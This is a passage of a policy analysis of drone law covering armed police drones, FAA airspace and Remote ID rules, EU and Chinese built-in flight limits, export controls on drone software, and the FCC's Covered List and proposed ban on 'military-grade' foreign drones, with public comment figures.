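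European aviation law deals with weapons only indirectly. Regulation 2019/947, which covers drone operations, bars drones in the low-risk "open" category from carrying dangerous goods, including explosives, and from dropping any material in flight. The rule is mainly meant to prevent accidents, so it also excludes crop spraying from the open category, and farmers need an authorisation to do it. Deliberate attacks fall under each member state's criminal and weapons laws.

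### Armed police drones

Section 363 has no exception for police, which weakens EFF's claim that companies' ethical commitments currently matter more than legislation. A police force that wanted to fly a drone carrying a gun would apparently need the FAA's permission. But Congress gave the FAA no criteria for granting it, and an aviation regulator has no special expertise in deciding when police should use force.

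The definition of a dangerous weapon is also unclear about devices meant to injure less severely. Pepper spray seldom causes death or serious injury, so a drone that sprays it might fall outside the ban. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), EFF's call for legislation, describes a company, Campus Guardian Angel, that planned to test such drones at schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The drones would swarm around a suspected gunman, distract him, crash into him and shoot irritants at him.

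The argument for these drones is that they could respond faster than police. A school shooter can kill many people before officers arrive, whereas a drone already in the building might reach him in seconds without endangering an officer. Supporters of lethal machines can also cite Dallas, where in 2016 police used a ground robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. The police had cornered him but could not approach safely. Because the robot did not fly, a law like section 363 would not have applied to it.

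EFF objects that the school drones are unproven, since online demonstrations mostly show them hitting stationary mannequins in tidy surroundings. In a real corridor, a gunman might shoot at the drone and hit children running away behind it. These are serious doubts about the product, but a good trial could answer some of them, and they don't rule out that a drone could be the least bad option.

The ACLU, a civil liberties group, made a different argument when it supported an earlier attempt in Congress to ban armed domestic drones. It said police officers often use Tasers unnecessarily, for instance to retaliate against nonviolent people who have angered them. If so, officers might be even more tempted to misuse a drone-mounted Taser, which they could fire from a control room instead of having to come within a few metres of someone. However, an officer at a screen cannot claim to have feared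 for his own life, which should make unjustified force harder to defend.

American legislators have argued about arming drones for more than a decade. The Next Web's *The ‘Preserving American Privacy Act’ would ban weaponizing of drones, warrantless use* (2013) described a bipartisan bill, which did not pass. North Dakota's 2015 law forbids police to use drones armed with lethal weapons but leaves less-lethal ones legal. Virginia bars its state and local agencies from deploying weaponised drones, with a narrow exception for certain facilities on its coast. San Francisco banned its police from using deadly force through robots in 2022.

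EFF thinks San Francisco's policy is too narrow. It wants laws that cover both drones and ground robots, forbid police to use them to cause any bodily harm, including with Tasers, rubber bullets or pepper spray, and stop cities from buying armed models. It also wants restrictions on general-purpose machines, which is sensible because a police force can add a weapon to an armable drone after buying it. The Justice Department's 2022 proposal would not have advanced EFF's aims, since it exempted anything that federal, state or local governments authorised.

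### Where a drone may fly

The oldest limit on American commercial drones is the requirement to keep them in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the FAA's Part 107 rules, introduced in 2016, the pilot or a chain of observers must be able to see the drone throughout the flight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. The requirement applies to the people flying the drone, whatever software they use, so an agronomist may let her drone choose its own path to a patch of thistles as long as someone keeps it in view.

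Automated flight is most useful when nobody has to watch the drone, and the FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would have to stay below 400 feet and start from designated places with controlled access. The proposal also covers cybersecurity and the authorization of operators. Official scrutiny would then begin before the flight and cover the company as well as the pilot. This would help the FAA keep track of delivery firms, but not of someone planning an attack, who would not apply for authorization.

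The final Part 108 rule is due on 7 December 2026. On 3 December it was still under review at the White House, where it had been since July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Much of the dispute has been about collisions rather than crime, because the proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones.

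In May, the FAA (2026) proposed a process for operators of sensitive sites to request drone restrictions, ten years after Congress first told it to create one. Only permanent facilities in 16 critical sectors, such as energy, dams and chemicals, could apply. Applicants would have to describe the drone traffic overhead, what a drone could damage and how the site is already protected. Each restriction would then go out for public comment. NATA's *FAA Extends Comment Period on Proposed Drone Restrictions Near Fixed-Site Facilities* (2026) gave 5 August as the deadline for comments on the proposal itself.

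The FAA states that the restriction would be a legal designation, not a geofence. It would not give the site any new power to bring a drone down. Pilots who follow FAA rules could still cross an ordinary restricted site if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the facility and spent as little time there as practicable. For the most sensitive sites, they would need permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA.

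If lawful pilots have to announce themselves and keep moving, guards can more easily recognise suspicious flights and concentrate on drones that do neither. The FAA estimates that restrictions at just over 9,000 sites would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. That seems cheap for a power station, though the estimate is little guide to how many attacks the restrictions would prevent.

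Knowingly entering national defense airspace is already a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison (CustomsMobile, *Violation of national defense airspace*). In December 2025, Congress added a maximum sentence of five years for repeat offenders. During the 2026 World Cup, pilots who entered restricted airspace risked penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation of the drone or criminal charges, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

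These powers can also restrict ordinary people with cameras. In January 2026 the FAA barred drones from flying within 3,000 feet horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of Homeland Security facilities and vehicles, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). The restricted area around a vehicle covers about 2.6 square kilometres and moves with it. A pilot could break the rule because an unmarked car had turned into the next street, and she could not have known this from a geofence map. The restriction affected people filming immigration arrests, whose footage may be the only independent record of what officers did.

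A June 2025 executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the FAA 180 days to publish temporary flight restrictions free of charge, in a format that geofencing software can easily read. This could help with failures like the one suspected over Los Angeles, where a drone may have lacked the latest map. Open autopilots could use the data as easily as DJI could. But the order did not require anyone to build a geofence or keep one up to date.

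Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies had explicit authority to disable a drone in flight. The SAFER SKIES Act gave state and local police and prison authorities a way to obtain the same authority against drones that pose a credible threat, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. An agency that knowingly acts without the required federal coordination can be fined up to $100,000 or have its authority suspended. These penalties are probably a sensible precaution, since bringing down the wrong drone can injure people below.

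### Making a drone identify itself

Remote ID is meant to help police identify who is flying a drone, for example over a stadium. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their position and information about the pilot's location during flight. The rule fully took effect in 2024, according to AAAE's *President Trump Issues Executive Orders to Promote New Entrants and Drone Security*.

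Remote ID rules place duties on manufacturers as well as pilots. Anyone who designs or produces a drone with built-in Remote ID must meet the technical requirements (Federal Register, 2022). The drone must test its Remote ID before take-off and must not take off if it isn't working, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. It must also keep checking during the flight and alert the pilot to any failure. The pilot must ensure that the drone broadcasts from take-off until shutdown, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 89.110 Operation of standard remote identification unmanned aircraft*.

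The manufacturer must also design the drone to reduce people's ability to tamper with Remote ID. This is a modest standard, since no manufacturer can promise that a skilled owner with tools will fail. An industry standards body had proposed that manufacturers hide certain settings from users, but in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), the FAA decided that this did not adequately ensure tamper resistance and added its own requirements. This is one of the few places where American drone law regulates a drone's software, and it protects only the Remote ID function.

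The FAA exempts home-built drones, which it defines as those an individual made solely for education or recreation, from the design rules. Their pilots must still attach a broadcast module or fly at a site the FAA has recognised for drones without Remote ID. The exemption does not cover companies that build drones with ArduPilot to sell.

According to Rupprecht Law, a drone weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less needs Remote ID only if its pilot flies under rules that require registration. Such a drone needs it when filming a garden for an estate agent, for example, but may not when the pilot is filming just for fun. Police drones must also comply with the Remote ID requirement.

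Remote ID works well for finding careless pilots, who may not have known about a restriction, because an officer with a receiver can use the signal to locate them. The 2025 executive order also directed the FAA to give police automated, real-time access to the personal details linked to each signal. But the signal contains nothing about the payload or the software, and someone planning an attack may not broadcast at all. Paterson and Khalil note that radio detection can struggle with modified and custom-built drones, which are also the most likely not to broadcast.

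They still see a benefit in making identification universal, because unauthorised flights would then stand out. The argument is good where nearly all lawful drones broadcast and another sensor, such as radar, can detect those that don't. It is weaker in the European Union, where a drone that isn't broadcasting may be legal. Most factory-built models sold there above 250 grams must have Remote ID, but a hobbyist may fly a home-built drone of up to 25 kilograms without it, well away from people and built-up areas, unless the local zone requires Remote ID.

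The United Kingdom is closing part of this gap. Since 1 January 2026 it has required Remote ID on most newly class-marked drones, and from 2028 the requirement will extend to home-built and older drones that weigh at least 100 grams and have a camera. It has also lowered to 100 grams the weight at which a pilot must pass a theory test. Someone who builds a drone for an attack can ignore these rules, but police will have fewer innocent explanations to consider when they detect a drone that doesn't identify itself.

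### Limits inside the drone

Paterson and Khalil overstate at least the American and European rules when they write that EU, British, American and Japanese rules all mandate geofencing. American Remote ID rules can keep a drone with a broken transmitter from taking off, but they don't block takeoff because an airport is nearby. The EU's Regulation 2019/945, which sets requirements for manufacturers, requires geo-awareness on many models. The drone must be able to load a map of restricted areas and warn the pilot before it enters one. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to block the flight as well, but if they choose to, the blocking function must work safely.

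A European manufacturer shows that a drone meets the rules by putting a class mark on it. The main classes for the open category differ in what their software has to do:

| Class | Maximum take-off weight | Remote ID and geo-awareness | Height or automation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | under 250 g | Not required | Cannot climb above 120 m |
| C1 | under 900 g | Both required | 120 m limit, which the pilot may be able to change |
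| C2 | under 4 kg | Both required | 120 m limit, which the pilot may be able to change |
| C3 | under 25 kg | Both required | 120 m limit, which the pilot may be able to change |
| C4 | under 25 kg | Not generally required | No automatic flight beyond basic stabilisation and a response to a lost link |

The C4 class, intended for model aircraft, is unusual because it depends directly on what the flight software can do. A manufacturer who added waypoint following to a C4 aircraft would take it out of the class, but an owner who did so at home could generally still fly it as a privately built drone, far from other people. National authorities can test products and order unsafe ones off the market, but they have no routine way to find out what owners install after buying them.

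Chinese law requires many more limits to be built into the aircraft. The interim regulations on drone flights, in force since January 2024, include technical limits even in their definitions of drone categories. A "micro" drone, which faces the lightest rules, must weigh less than 250 grams empty and be unable to fly higher than 50 metres or faster than 40 kilometres an hour. "Light" and "small" drones, which can weigh up to 25 kilograms at take-off, must be able to keep to permitted airspace and let the authorities track them reliably.

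Mandatory national standards turn these principles into duties for manufacturers. One has required an electronic fence and remote identification since June 2024. Newer standards took effect on 1 May 2026 and cover in-flight identification, registration and activation. Owners must register under their real names, and manufacturers must build drones that will not fly until the owner has activated them. In the United States, by contrast, a drone will fly even if its buyer neglects to register it. The National Governors Association notes in *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* that an unknown number of American drones are unregistered, in addition to the almost 800,000 that are registered.

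China also regulates alterations to drones. Anyone who changes a factory characteristic such as speed, flying height or the ability to stay within permitted airspace has to update the drone's details on a government platform, and modifications to small drones have to meet the mandatory standards. In the United States, raising the height limit in a drone's firmware may create a copyright problem, but the owner breaks no aviation rule unless she then flies too high.

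Breaches are easier to find in China as well, at least among factory-built drones. Pilots of all but micro drones must make sure that the aircraft reports its identity to the government platform, so officials don't need a receiver nearby. The system relies much more on stopping drones from flying than on deterring their owners, and the fines are small. Flying an unregistered drone can bring a fine of 200 yuan (about $28), or between 2,000 and 20,000 yuan in a serious case.

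That makes it a stronger version of the controls that DJI once applied voluntarily, but like them, it does little to restrict someone who builds a drone around an open autopilot. The drawback for everyone else is that the government can know who owns each drone and follow most of them in flight. This would help police investigate an attack, but also identify a journalist who had filmed a protest. It is not known whether the Chinese limits have prevented any deliberate attack.

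### Custom code and the limits of enforcement

If the agronomist's developer replaced her thistle finder with a program that searched for people, hardly any of these rules would apply differently, because the drone would weigh the same, broadcast the same identity and carry the same camera. American law would come into play if she attached a weapon, flew into a restricted zone or committed some other crime. European regulators might ask whether the new program made the drone autonomous, since they bar autonomous flights from the open category, but a program that searches for people need be no more autonomous than one that searches for weeds.

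Some rules apply to things that only software makes practical. Part 107 forbids one person to fly several drones at once without a waiver. China requires advance approval for swarms and for flights that a pilot controls through the internet or mobile networks, even in airspace where other small drones can fly freely. These activities are better targets for regulation than code in general, because officials can observe a swarm but not a programmer's intentions. The rules also cover some of the abilities most useful in a large attack. However, a rule on swarms requires approval for a light show with 200 drones but may not cover a single drone steered by a program that recognises faces.

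A regulator could go further and require developers to register programs with particular abilities, such as following a person or coordinating a swarm. It would then have to decide whether a program that follows a skier for a holiday film differs from one that follows a politician. The difference may be in how the owner uses the program, and she can change that use after the regulator approves the code. Volunteers in other countries could also publish similar programs without registering them.

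Even the existing rules are lightly enforced. The FAA announced in 2024 that it had proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people for drone violations between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600 each. That is little more than one person a month in a country with hundreds of thousands of registered drones. It is also far fewer than the number of flights near Daytona Beach alone that ASSURE could not match to an approval. Some of those flights may have been lawful, and the FAA often prefers a warning to a fine, so the comparison doesn't show what share of violations are punished. But it suggests that a pilot who breaks an airspace rule has little reason to expect a penalty. A programmer whose code broke a rule would have even less reason to expect one, because code is harder to observe than a flight.

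## Export controls and import rules for drone software

Aviation law barely regulates the code in a drone, but trade law has covered software for decades. Export controls require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods, programs or technical knowledge abroad. Governments wrote them mainly to deny military technology to rival states. The United States now also uses import rules, which keep products out of the home market, to block foreign drones.

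### How export lists reach software

The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department's list covers dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The two entries that matter most for small drones are in Category VIII of the Munitions List, which covers aircraft.

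Entry VIII(a)(5) covers drones "specially designed to incorporate a defense article", as quoted by the US radio regulator, the FCC (2026). A defence article is anything on the Munitions List, such as a missile. Section 120.41 of ITAR sets the test for "specially designed", which depends largely on what the developers intended to make. A program generally counts as civilian if its developers meant it for both military and civilian products and have records from the time to prove it. The entry therefore does not cover a survey drone merely because it could carry a weapon.

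Entry VIII(h)(12) covers swarm control. In the FCC's paraphrase, it applies to flight control systems specially designed to manage drones that coordinate with each other without human intervention, for instance to avoid collisions, keep formation or synchronise targeting. Much of swarm control is code, so this entry comes closer to regulating software than most drone law does.

Category VIII also covers technical data directly related to the listed aircraft and systems, and section 120.33 of ITAR counts software as technical data. A company therefore needs a licence to email the source code of a controlled swarm system to a foreign customer, just as it would to ship the aircraft. Showing the code to a foreign engineer in the company's California office can also count as an export.

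### Why published code mostly escapes

People in other countries download ArduPilot and PX4 every day without an export licence, because section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes published software from the regulations. Under section 734.7, software is published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion applies no matter who downloads the code, including a foreign army.

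Section 734.7 has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm. The firearms exception shows that the government can bring a narrow class of published files back under control. It has made no similar exception for flight software.

The exclusion complicates Righetti and Boulanin's proposal to restrict access to high-risk repositories. Code given only to approved users may no longer count as published, in which case the maintainer would have to work out whether it is on a control list and which users need a licence. Maintainers usually have no such duty if they give the same code to everyone, so export law gives them a reason not to restrict access.

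ITAR is stricter. Section 120.34 excludes information in the "public domain", but defines this by listing routes such as bookshops, libraries, patents, open conferences and university research. Other public release needs a government agency's approval. Posting something online isn't on the list, so a programmer who writes a swarm controller covered by VIII(h)(12) can't safely remove the control by uploading it. The State Department took this view in 2013, when it told the company Defense Distributed to take down files for 3D-printed guns. Years of litigation followed, partly because American courts have treated source code as a form of speech.

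Both exclusions cover the code but not help with using it. ITAR separately controls "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design or modify military equipment. An American ArduPilot developer who helped a foreign army fit the autopilot to an armed drone might need a licence even if all the code were public.

### European and Chinese controls

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, applies to goods and to software sent abroad electronically. Its control list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states agree on what to control, and the US Commerce Department uses much the same entries. Entry 9A012 covers civilian drones designed to fly beyond the operator's natural sight if they can stay up for an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour. Entry 9D004 includes software specially designed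 or modified to operate such drones.

A camera drone that flies for 40 minutes and can handle gusts of up to 12 metres a second (43.2 kilometres an hour) would fall just short of the gust threshold. The agronomist could take hers to a conference in Kenya without a licence under this entry, but a model that can handle slightly stronger gusts might need one.

The EU list's General Software Note excludes software in the public domain, meaning software available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction under this definition, so an open-source licence such as ArduPilot's should not bring the code back under control. The EU can also require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer intends it for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. That rule can stop a company from selling to a suspicious customer, but it is less useful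 when a volunteer publishes code, because there is no customer to question.

China controls some of the same abilities with simpler thresholds. A 2024 Chinese announcement covers radio links that reach more than 50 kilometres and ground stations that can control more than 10 aircraft, according to *Seeking Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade* (2026), a comment to the FCC by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The 10-aircraft limit is easier to apply than the American test of whether drones coordinate without human intervention, but it could cover a ground station for a small light show and miss one for five drones that plan their own movements. The announcement also forbids exporters to sell any civilian drone abroad if they know, or should know, that the buyer wants it for military purposes or terrorism.

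Export controls in one country can also hinder import checks in another. In 2026 FCC investigators sent questions to XAG, a Chinese maker of agricultural drones. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), XAG asked for 60 more days to answer two of them because Chinese export law might forbid it to release the information. The FCC replied that foreign law was no excuse. The FCC's account doesn't establish whether XAG had a real legal problem or was stalling.

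### The Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) became involved because drones contain radios. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. By law, it also keeps the Covered List of communications equipment judged an unacceptable security risk. It can add a product only when a national security authority has made that judgement.

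On 22 December 2025, the FCC added every foreign-made drone and "critical component" to its Covered List. Two weeks later, the FCC (2026) issued a question-and-answer sheet that lists flight controllers, ground stations, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors among the components, along with "any associated software". A component counts only if its makers intended it primarily for drones, so an ordinary camera that can be attached to a drone does not count.

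The security agencies behind the decision were worried about attacks, surveillance and stolen data. They also objected that relying on foreign drones weakens the American drone industry. That objection is partly economic, but a country that can't make its own drones would have a serious problem in a war.

The listing stopped new models from getting authorisation, but shops could still import and sell models the FCC had already approved, and owners could still fly them. The listing affects software mainly when it comes installed in new hardware. The FCC says that devices that didn't need authorisation before still don't need it, and a downloaded program isn't a device. A new flight controller board from a foreign factory could therefore be barred from the American market, but people in the United States could probably still download an autopilot written by volunteers in Australia and Switzerland.

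For most companies, whether a drone is on the FCC's list depends on where they make it, and the FCC states that the producer's nationality is irrelevant. A drone made in a Munich factory is on the list. DJI and Autel are exceptions because section 1709 of a 2024 defence law names them and their equipment.

Exemptions followed on 7 January 2026, after the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, decided that some listed drones were safe. One covers models on the Blue UAS list, which the military has cleared for its own purchases. Another covers drones that meet the Buy American standard, which requires assembly in the United States with at least 65% of the components, by value, produced there. Makers of other drones can apply for individual approval but must submit a plan to move production to the United States, although the plan itself doesn't make their software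 safer.

The first two exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but in July the FCC (2026) extended them by a year and removed the expiry date for individual approvals. It had exempted toy drones in June.

Sorting by origin gives companies a reason to hide where a drone comes from. Applicants must certify that their product isn't foreign, but they don't have to provide specific evidence, according to the FCC's question-and-answer sheet. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans* reports that Odyssey Robot told the FCC it made its drone in California and that a company called eTak assembled it in Texas. eTak denied any involvement with Odyssey, and Odyssey's own test report gave Shenzhen as the test location. In July the FCC began proceedings to revoke the drone's authorisations, its first such action against a drone company for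 evading the list.

Code can also reveal a product's origin. On 17 July the FCC proposed to stop sales of listed equipment from nine companies, including XAG. It had opened an investigation into one of them, Xtra, after press reports that its devices contained hardware and code copied from equipment covered by section 1709. Seven others faced similar questions about copied hardware. None of these eight companies answered the investigators' letters as the FCC required.

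### The update rule and its waiver

The Covered List nearly blocked most security updates to drones that Americans already owned. In October 2025, two months before adding drones to the list, the FCC barred listed equipment from "permissive changes", which a manufacturer can make to an authorised product without applying for a new authorisation. Most software updates that fix security flaws are Class I permissive changes, which don't degrade the characteristics the manufacturer reported to the FCC and usually need no filing.

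Together, the October rule and the December listing would have blocked security updates for foreign-made drones, even those authorised years earlier. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) acknowledged this on 21 January and suspended the rule for such updates until at least 1 January 2027. The waiver covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", which the FCC interprets broadly to include updates that keep a drone compatible with new operating systems.

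In May the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029. It also expanded the waiver to cover Class II changes, which are larger and require the manufacturer to file test results. The office said it would recommend making the waiver permanent.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a stranger take control of a drone used by hundreds of fire departments. Without the waiver, the manufacturer could have written a fix but not lawfully distributed it. The departments would have had to ground their drones or fly them with a known flaw that attackers would have had years to exploit. The rule would have made the drones still in use easier to attack, despite being a response to their supposed danger.

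The FCC was right to allow updates that repair security flaws, because such flaws turn up in every complicated product and anyone who learns of one can use it. The argument for blocking updates is still respectable, since a hostile manufacturer, or a government that controlled it, could use a validly signed update to install harmful code in thousands of drones at once. That possibility is less certain than the flaws are. The FCC could have reduced the risk by having an independent laboratory test major updates, but the waiver doesn't require this.

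The end date is also a problem. A sheriff who bought a foreign drone in 2026 may want to fly it until 2031 but can't yet know whether it will get security updates for the last two years.

### The "military-grade" proposal

On 21 July 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and stop the import and sale of some foreign drones that it had already authorised. The proposal covers listed drones and components that the FCC calls "military-grade". A product needs to fit only one of seven categories:

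| Category | The FCC's main reason | Where the definition comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of 55 pounds (25 kg) or more at take-off | They carry more, fly further and could be used in a major attack | Aviation rules for small drones |
| Drones that can dispense "economic poison", such as weedkiller | They could spread hazardous substances | Aviation rules for agricultural aircraft |
| Drones with thermal imaging | They can see in darkness and find hidden heat sources | A Homeland Security page on thermal imagers |
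| Drones with LiDAR, which measures distance by laser | They can map terrain and navigate without satellites | A Justice Department guide to LiDAR in criminal justice |
| Docking stations | They allow flights around the clock and could support swarms | A journal review of docking stations |
| Drones specially designed to incorporate a defence article | They allow cheap precision strikes and electronic warfare | Munitions List VIII(a)(5) |
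| Swarming drones and their control systems | They are hard to detect and could overwhelm defences | Munitions List VIII(h)(12), with an addition for formation flying |

The FCC says it based the definition on other agencies' rules for high-risk drones and on talks with security agencies. But only the last two categories draw on a list of military goods. The 55-pound limit is where the FAA's simpler safety rules stop applying, and a heavy drone can be dangerous in an accident without being suited to war. The thermal and LiDAR categories have no minimum range or resolution, so they cover a tiny sensor that keeps a camera drone from hitting trees as well as a military one.

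The proposal would not affect drones that are exempt from the Covered List, including toys, Blue UAS models and those that meet the Buy American standard. Companies could still import drones for product testing or for the federal government, but state and local police have no such exemption. Sales would have to stop 180 days after publication in the Federal Register. Owners could keep flying drones they had already bought. The FCC's text rules out retroactive restrictions on those drones, although *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026), in the gun magazine Recoil, suggests that the rules might ban some features retroactively.

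The effect on the agronomist would depend on the hardware she wanted, not her code. Her thistle finder could run on a new foreign drone with an ordinary camera. If the drone also used LiDAR to avoid pylons, or sprayed the thistles it found, she could no longer buy that model new unless it had an exemption. A foreign-made DJI Dock would also become unavailable, which would remove a common way to connect a DJI drone to outside servers without a pilot present.

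The FCC's swarm category includes light shows. Its first part follows the Munitions List and covers control systems for drones that coordinate autonomously. Its second part covers drones built to fly in "coordinated and synchronized formations" and gives light shows as an example. Most light-show drones follow paths planned beforehand, as the survey drone does, so they don't need to make decisions together. The FCC has extended an export control on autonomous coordination to drones that fly in formation without coordinating autonomously. It has some reason to worry, since a company that can launch 500 drones at once has an unusual ability, but if the concern is how many drones can fly at once, limiting that number would address it more directly.

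### What the comments said

The Federal Register published the proposal on 3 August, and the public had until 2 September to comment. Three parties, including the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, asked for more time. The FCC refused all three requests on 28 August in *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS* (2026).

*We analyzed all 3,824 comments the FCC received on the drone ban*, by the pilot-training company Pilot Institute, classified 16 comments as in favour of the rule as written, 3,770 (98.6%) as against it and 38 as taking no position. Of those against, 811 accepted the security goal but rejected the rule's scope.

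DroneXL (2026) reports the results by question. Most people answered only what concerned them, so the totals differ:

| Question | Filings that addressed it | Answers |
|---|---:|---|
| Does the definition fit military-grade drones? | 1,584 | 1,575 too broad, 5 adequate, 4 too narrow |
| How serious is the security risk? | 1,055 | 30 as acute as the FCC said, 298 real but manageable, 727 overstated |
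| Would the economic impact be minor? | 1,701 | 1,686 severe harm, 14 net benefit, 1 agreed it would be minor |
| Is 180 days the right delay? | 443 | 439 wanted longer, 2 adequate, 2 wanted an immediate ban |

These figures are a poor guide to public opinion, since people who stand to lose their equipment are the most likely to comment. Pilot Institute and DroneXL themselves filed against the rule, and 218 filings reused template wording. Pilot Institute discloses these limits and lets readers look up the original filings. It also warns that separating flat opposition from opposition to the rule's scope took a lot of judgement.

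In 990 filings, people asked the FCC to define military-grade drones by weapons, electronic warfare or hostile autonomy rather than by common sensors. Reuters objected that LiDAR had no threshold. In some 415 filings, people argued that nobody had documented a foreign manufacturer exploiting these drones, and in 176, including DJI's, they questioned whether the FCC had the legal power to act. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that the company also complained that the regulator was going back on its word. DJI has a point, because the FCC's January question-and-answer sheet said that authorised models could generally stay on sale. But the FCC had already created the procedure for withdrawing them in October 2025.

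The cost estimates in 406 filings had a median of $16,464 per firm. A data protection coalition estimated that replacing the 83,972 DJI drones registered in 2023 would cost an additional $1.12 billion, or about $13,300 each. The proposal would not ground any of these drones and would leave some DJI models on sale, so owners would incur the cost only as their drones wore out. The estimate also excludes DJI drones registered in other years and drones from other foreign makers, so the total could be higher or lower.

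Rescuers made the most troubling objection. They use thermal cameras to find missing people at night, and 598 filings raised search and rescue or firefighting. DroneXL's *Spray Drone Group Seeks FCC Carve-Out as Westborough Votes to Ban Pads* reports that Kyle Nordfors, of a search and rescue team in Utah, credits drones with saving 25 to 30 lives and cutting searches from four and a half hours to less than one hour. He says no American drone matches the ones he uses. Better American drones may arrive, but one dealer quoted a Skydio X10 at two to four times the price of the foreign thermal drone it would replace. The National Sheriffs' Association asked the FCC to protect existing stocks or give state and local agencies a temporary exemption. That request seems reasonable, since the FCC already proposes to let federal agencies buy the same drones.

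### The security case

FDD filed the fullest defence of the rule, arguing that these features have already proved useful in combat. Ukrainian units have used DJI's Mavic 3 for reconnaissance and to direct artillery, and the Chinese military is adding LiDAR to ground robots and tanks. FDD also points to DJI's Agras T100, a crop sprayer that weighs 386 pounds at take-off.

The examples show that the features are useful to armies, but lorries and mobile phones are too, so usefulness alone can't make a product military-grade. FDD accepts that not every heavy drone is a threat. Its better argument concerns capable drones made by a manufacturer that a hostile state can pressure. A foreign government that could reach a fleet of large sprayers through their software could do more damage than with a fleet of small camera drones. A thermal camera over a power station also collects more sensitive information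 than an ordinary camera.

This would justify strict rules for drones whose software the manufacturer can reach remotely. It is a weaker reason to ban a drone that works offline or one made in a friendly country. FDD replies that exemptions can handle such cases, and that a broad exemption for friendly countries would invite Chinese companies to set up subsidiaries there. The Odyssey case gives that worry some support. But the exemption process then has to be quick, because a fire department can't use the drone while its application is pending.

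Supporters also had economic reasons. Three American makers of agricultural drones filed nearly identical comments asking for a ban on named Chinese competitors. The Agricultural Drone Initiative, a coalition that includes American makers of spray drones, said that Chinese companies had sold drones for up to $30,000 less than a fair price and had driven two American makers out of business. If that is true, an anti-dumping case, which DroneXL suggested, would address the problem more directly than a security rule.

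The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone to American drone companies and related firms since the December listing. The FCC's chairman has used a similar figure of $5 billion, but according to DroneXL, its footnotes mix investments already made with a company valuation and five-year pledges. The listing may well have attracted money, but these totals don't show how much would have been invested without it.

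According to Timm, the proposal was still pending on 1 December 2026, three months after comments closed. Two FCC bureaus can adopt it without a vote of the full commission. Even if they published a final rule on 31 December, the proposed delay would let sales continue until 29 June 2027.

### What each rule sorts by

These laws use different tests to decide which drones and programs are dangerous:

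| Rule | Main test | Effect on software |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions List VIII(a)(5) | Intended design | Covers code directly related to a drone designed for military equipment |
| Munitions List VIII(h)(12) | Intended design and capability | Covers swarm control, unless the code is in the public domain |
| EU dual-use list | Capability, with checks on some military users | Covers code made to operate listed drones, but not published code |
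| China's 2024 controls | Capability, with a ban on known military users | Covers ground stations for more than 10 aircraft |
| FCC Covered List | Place of production, plus named companies | Covers software associated with listed components |
| "Military-grade" proposal | Place of production, then capability, with federal users exempt | Adds a sales ban on foreign swarm control systems |

A test based on intended design exempts most civilian products, including ordinary drones that someone later arms. Capability is easier to check on a specification sheet, but a test based on it also covers drones that rescuers and farmers use. The user's purpose matters most for misuse, but it is the hardest thing for a seller to verify. The government can use a drone's origin to help judge who might control the manufacturer, but not to predict what the owner will do.

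The FCC's proposal mixes these concerns. Several of the dangers it cites, such as an attack with a heavy drone or the spread of a hazardous substance, are things a malicious owner could do. Yet an American-made drone with the same payload, thermal camera and swarm software would stay on sale to anyone. The proposal makes sense if the main danger is a foreign manufacturer or the government behind it, but much less sense as protection against a person planning an attack, who could buy the American model or a used foreign one, or build a drone and download the code.
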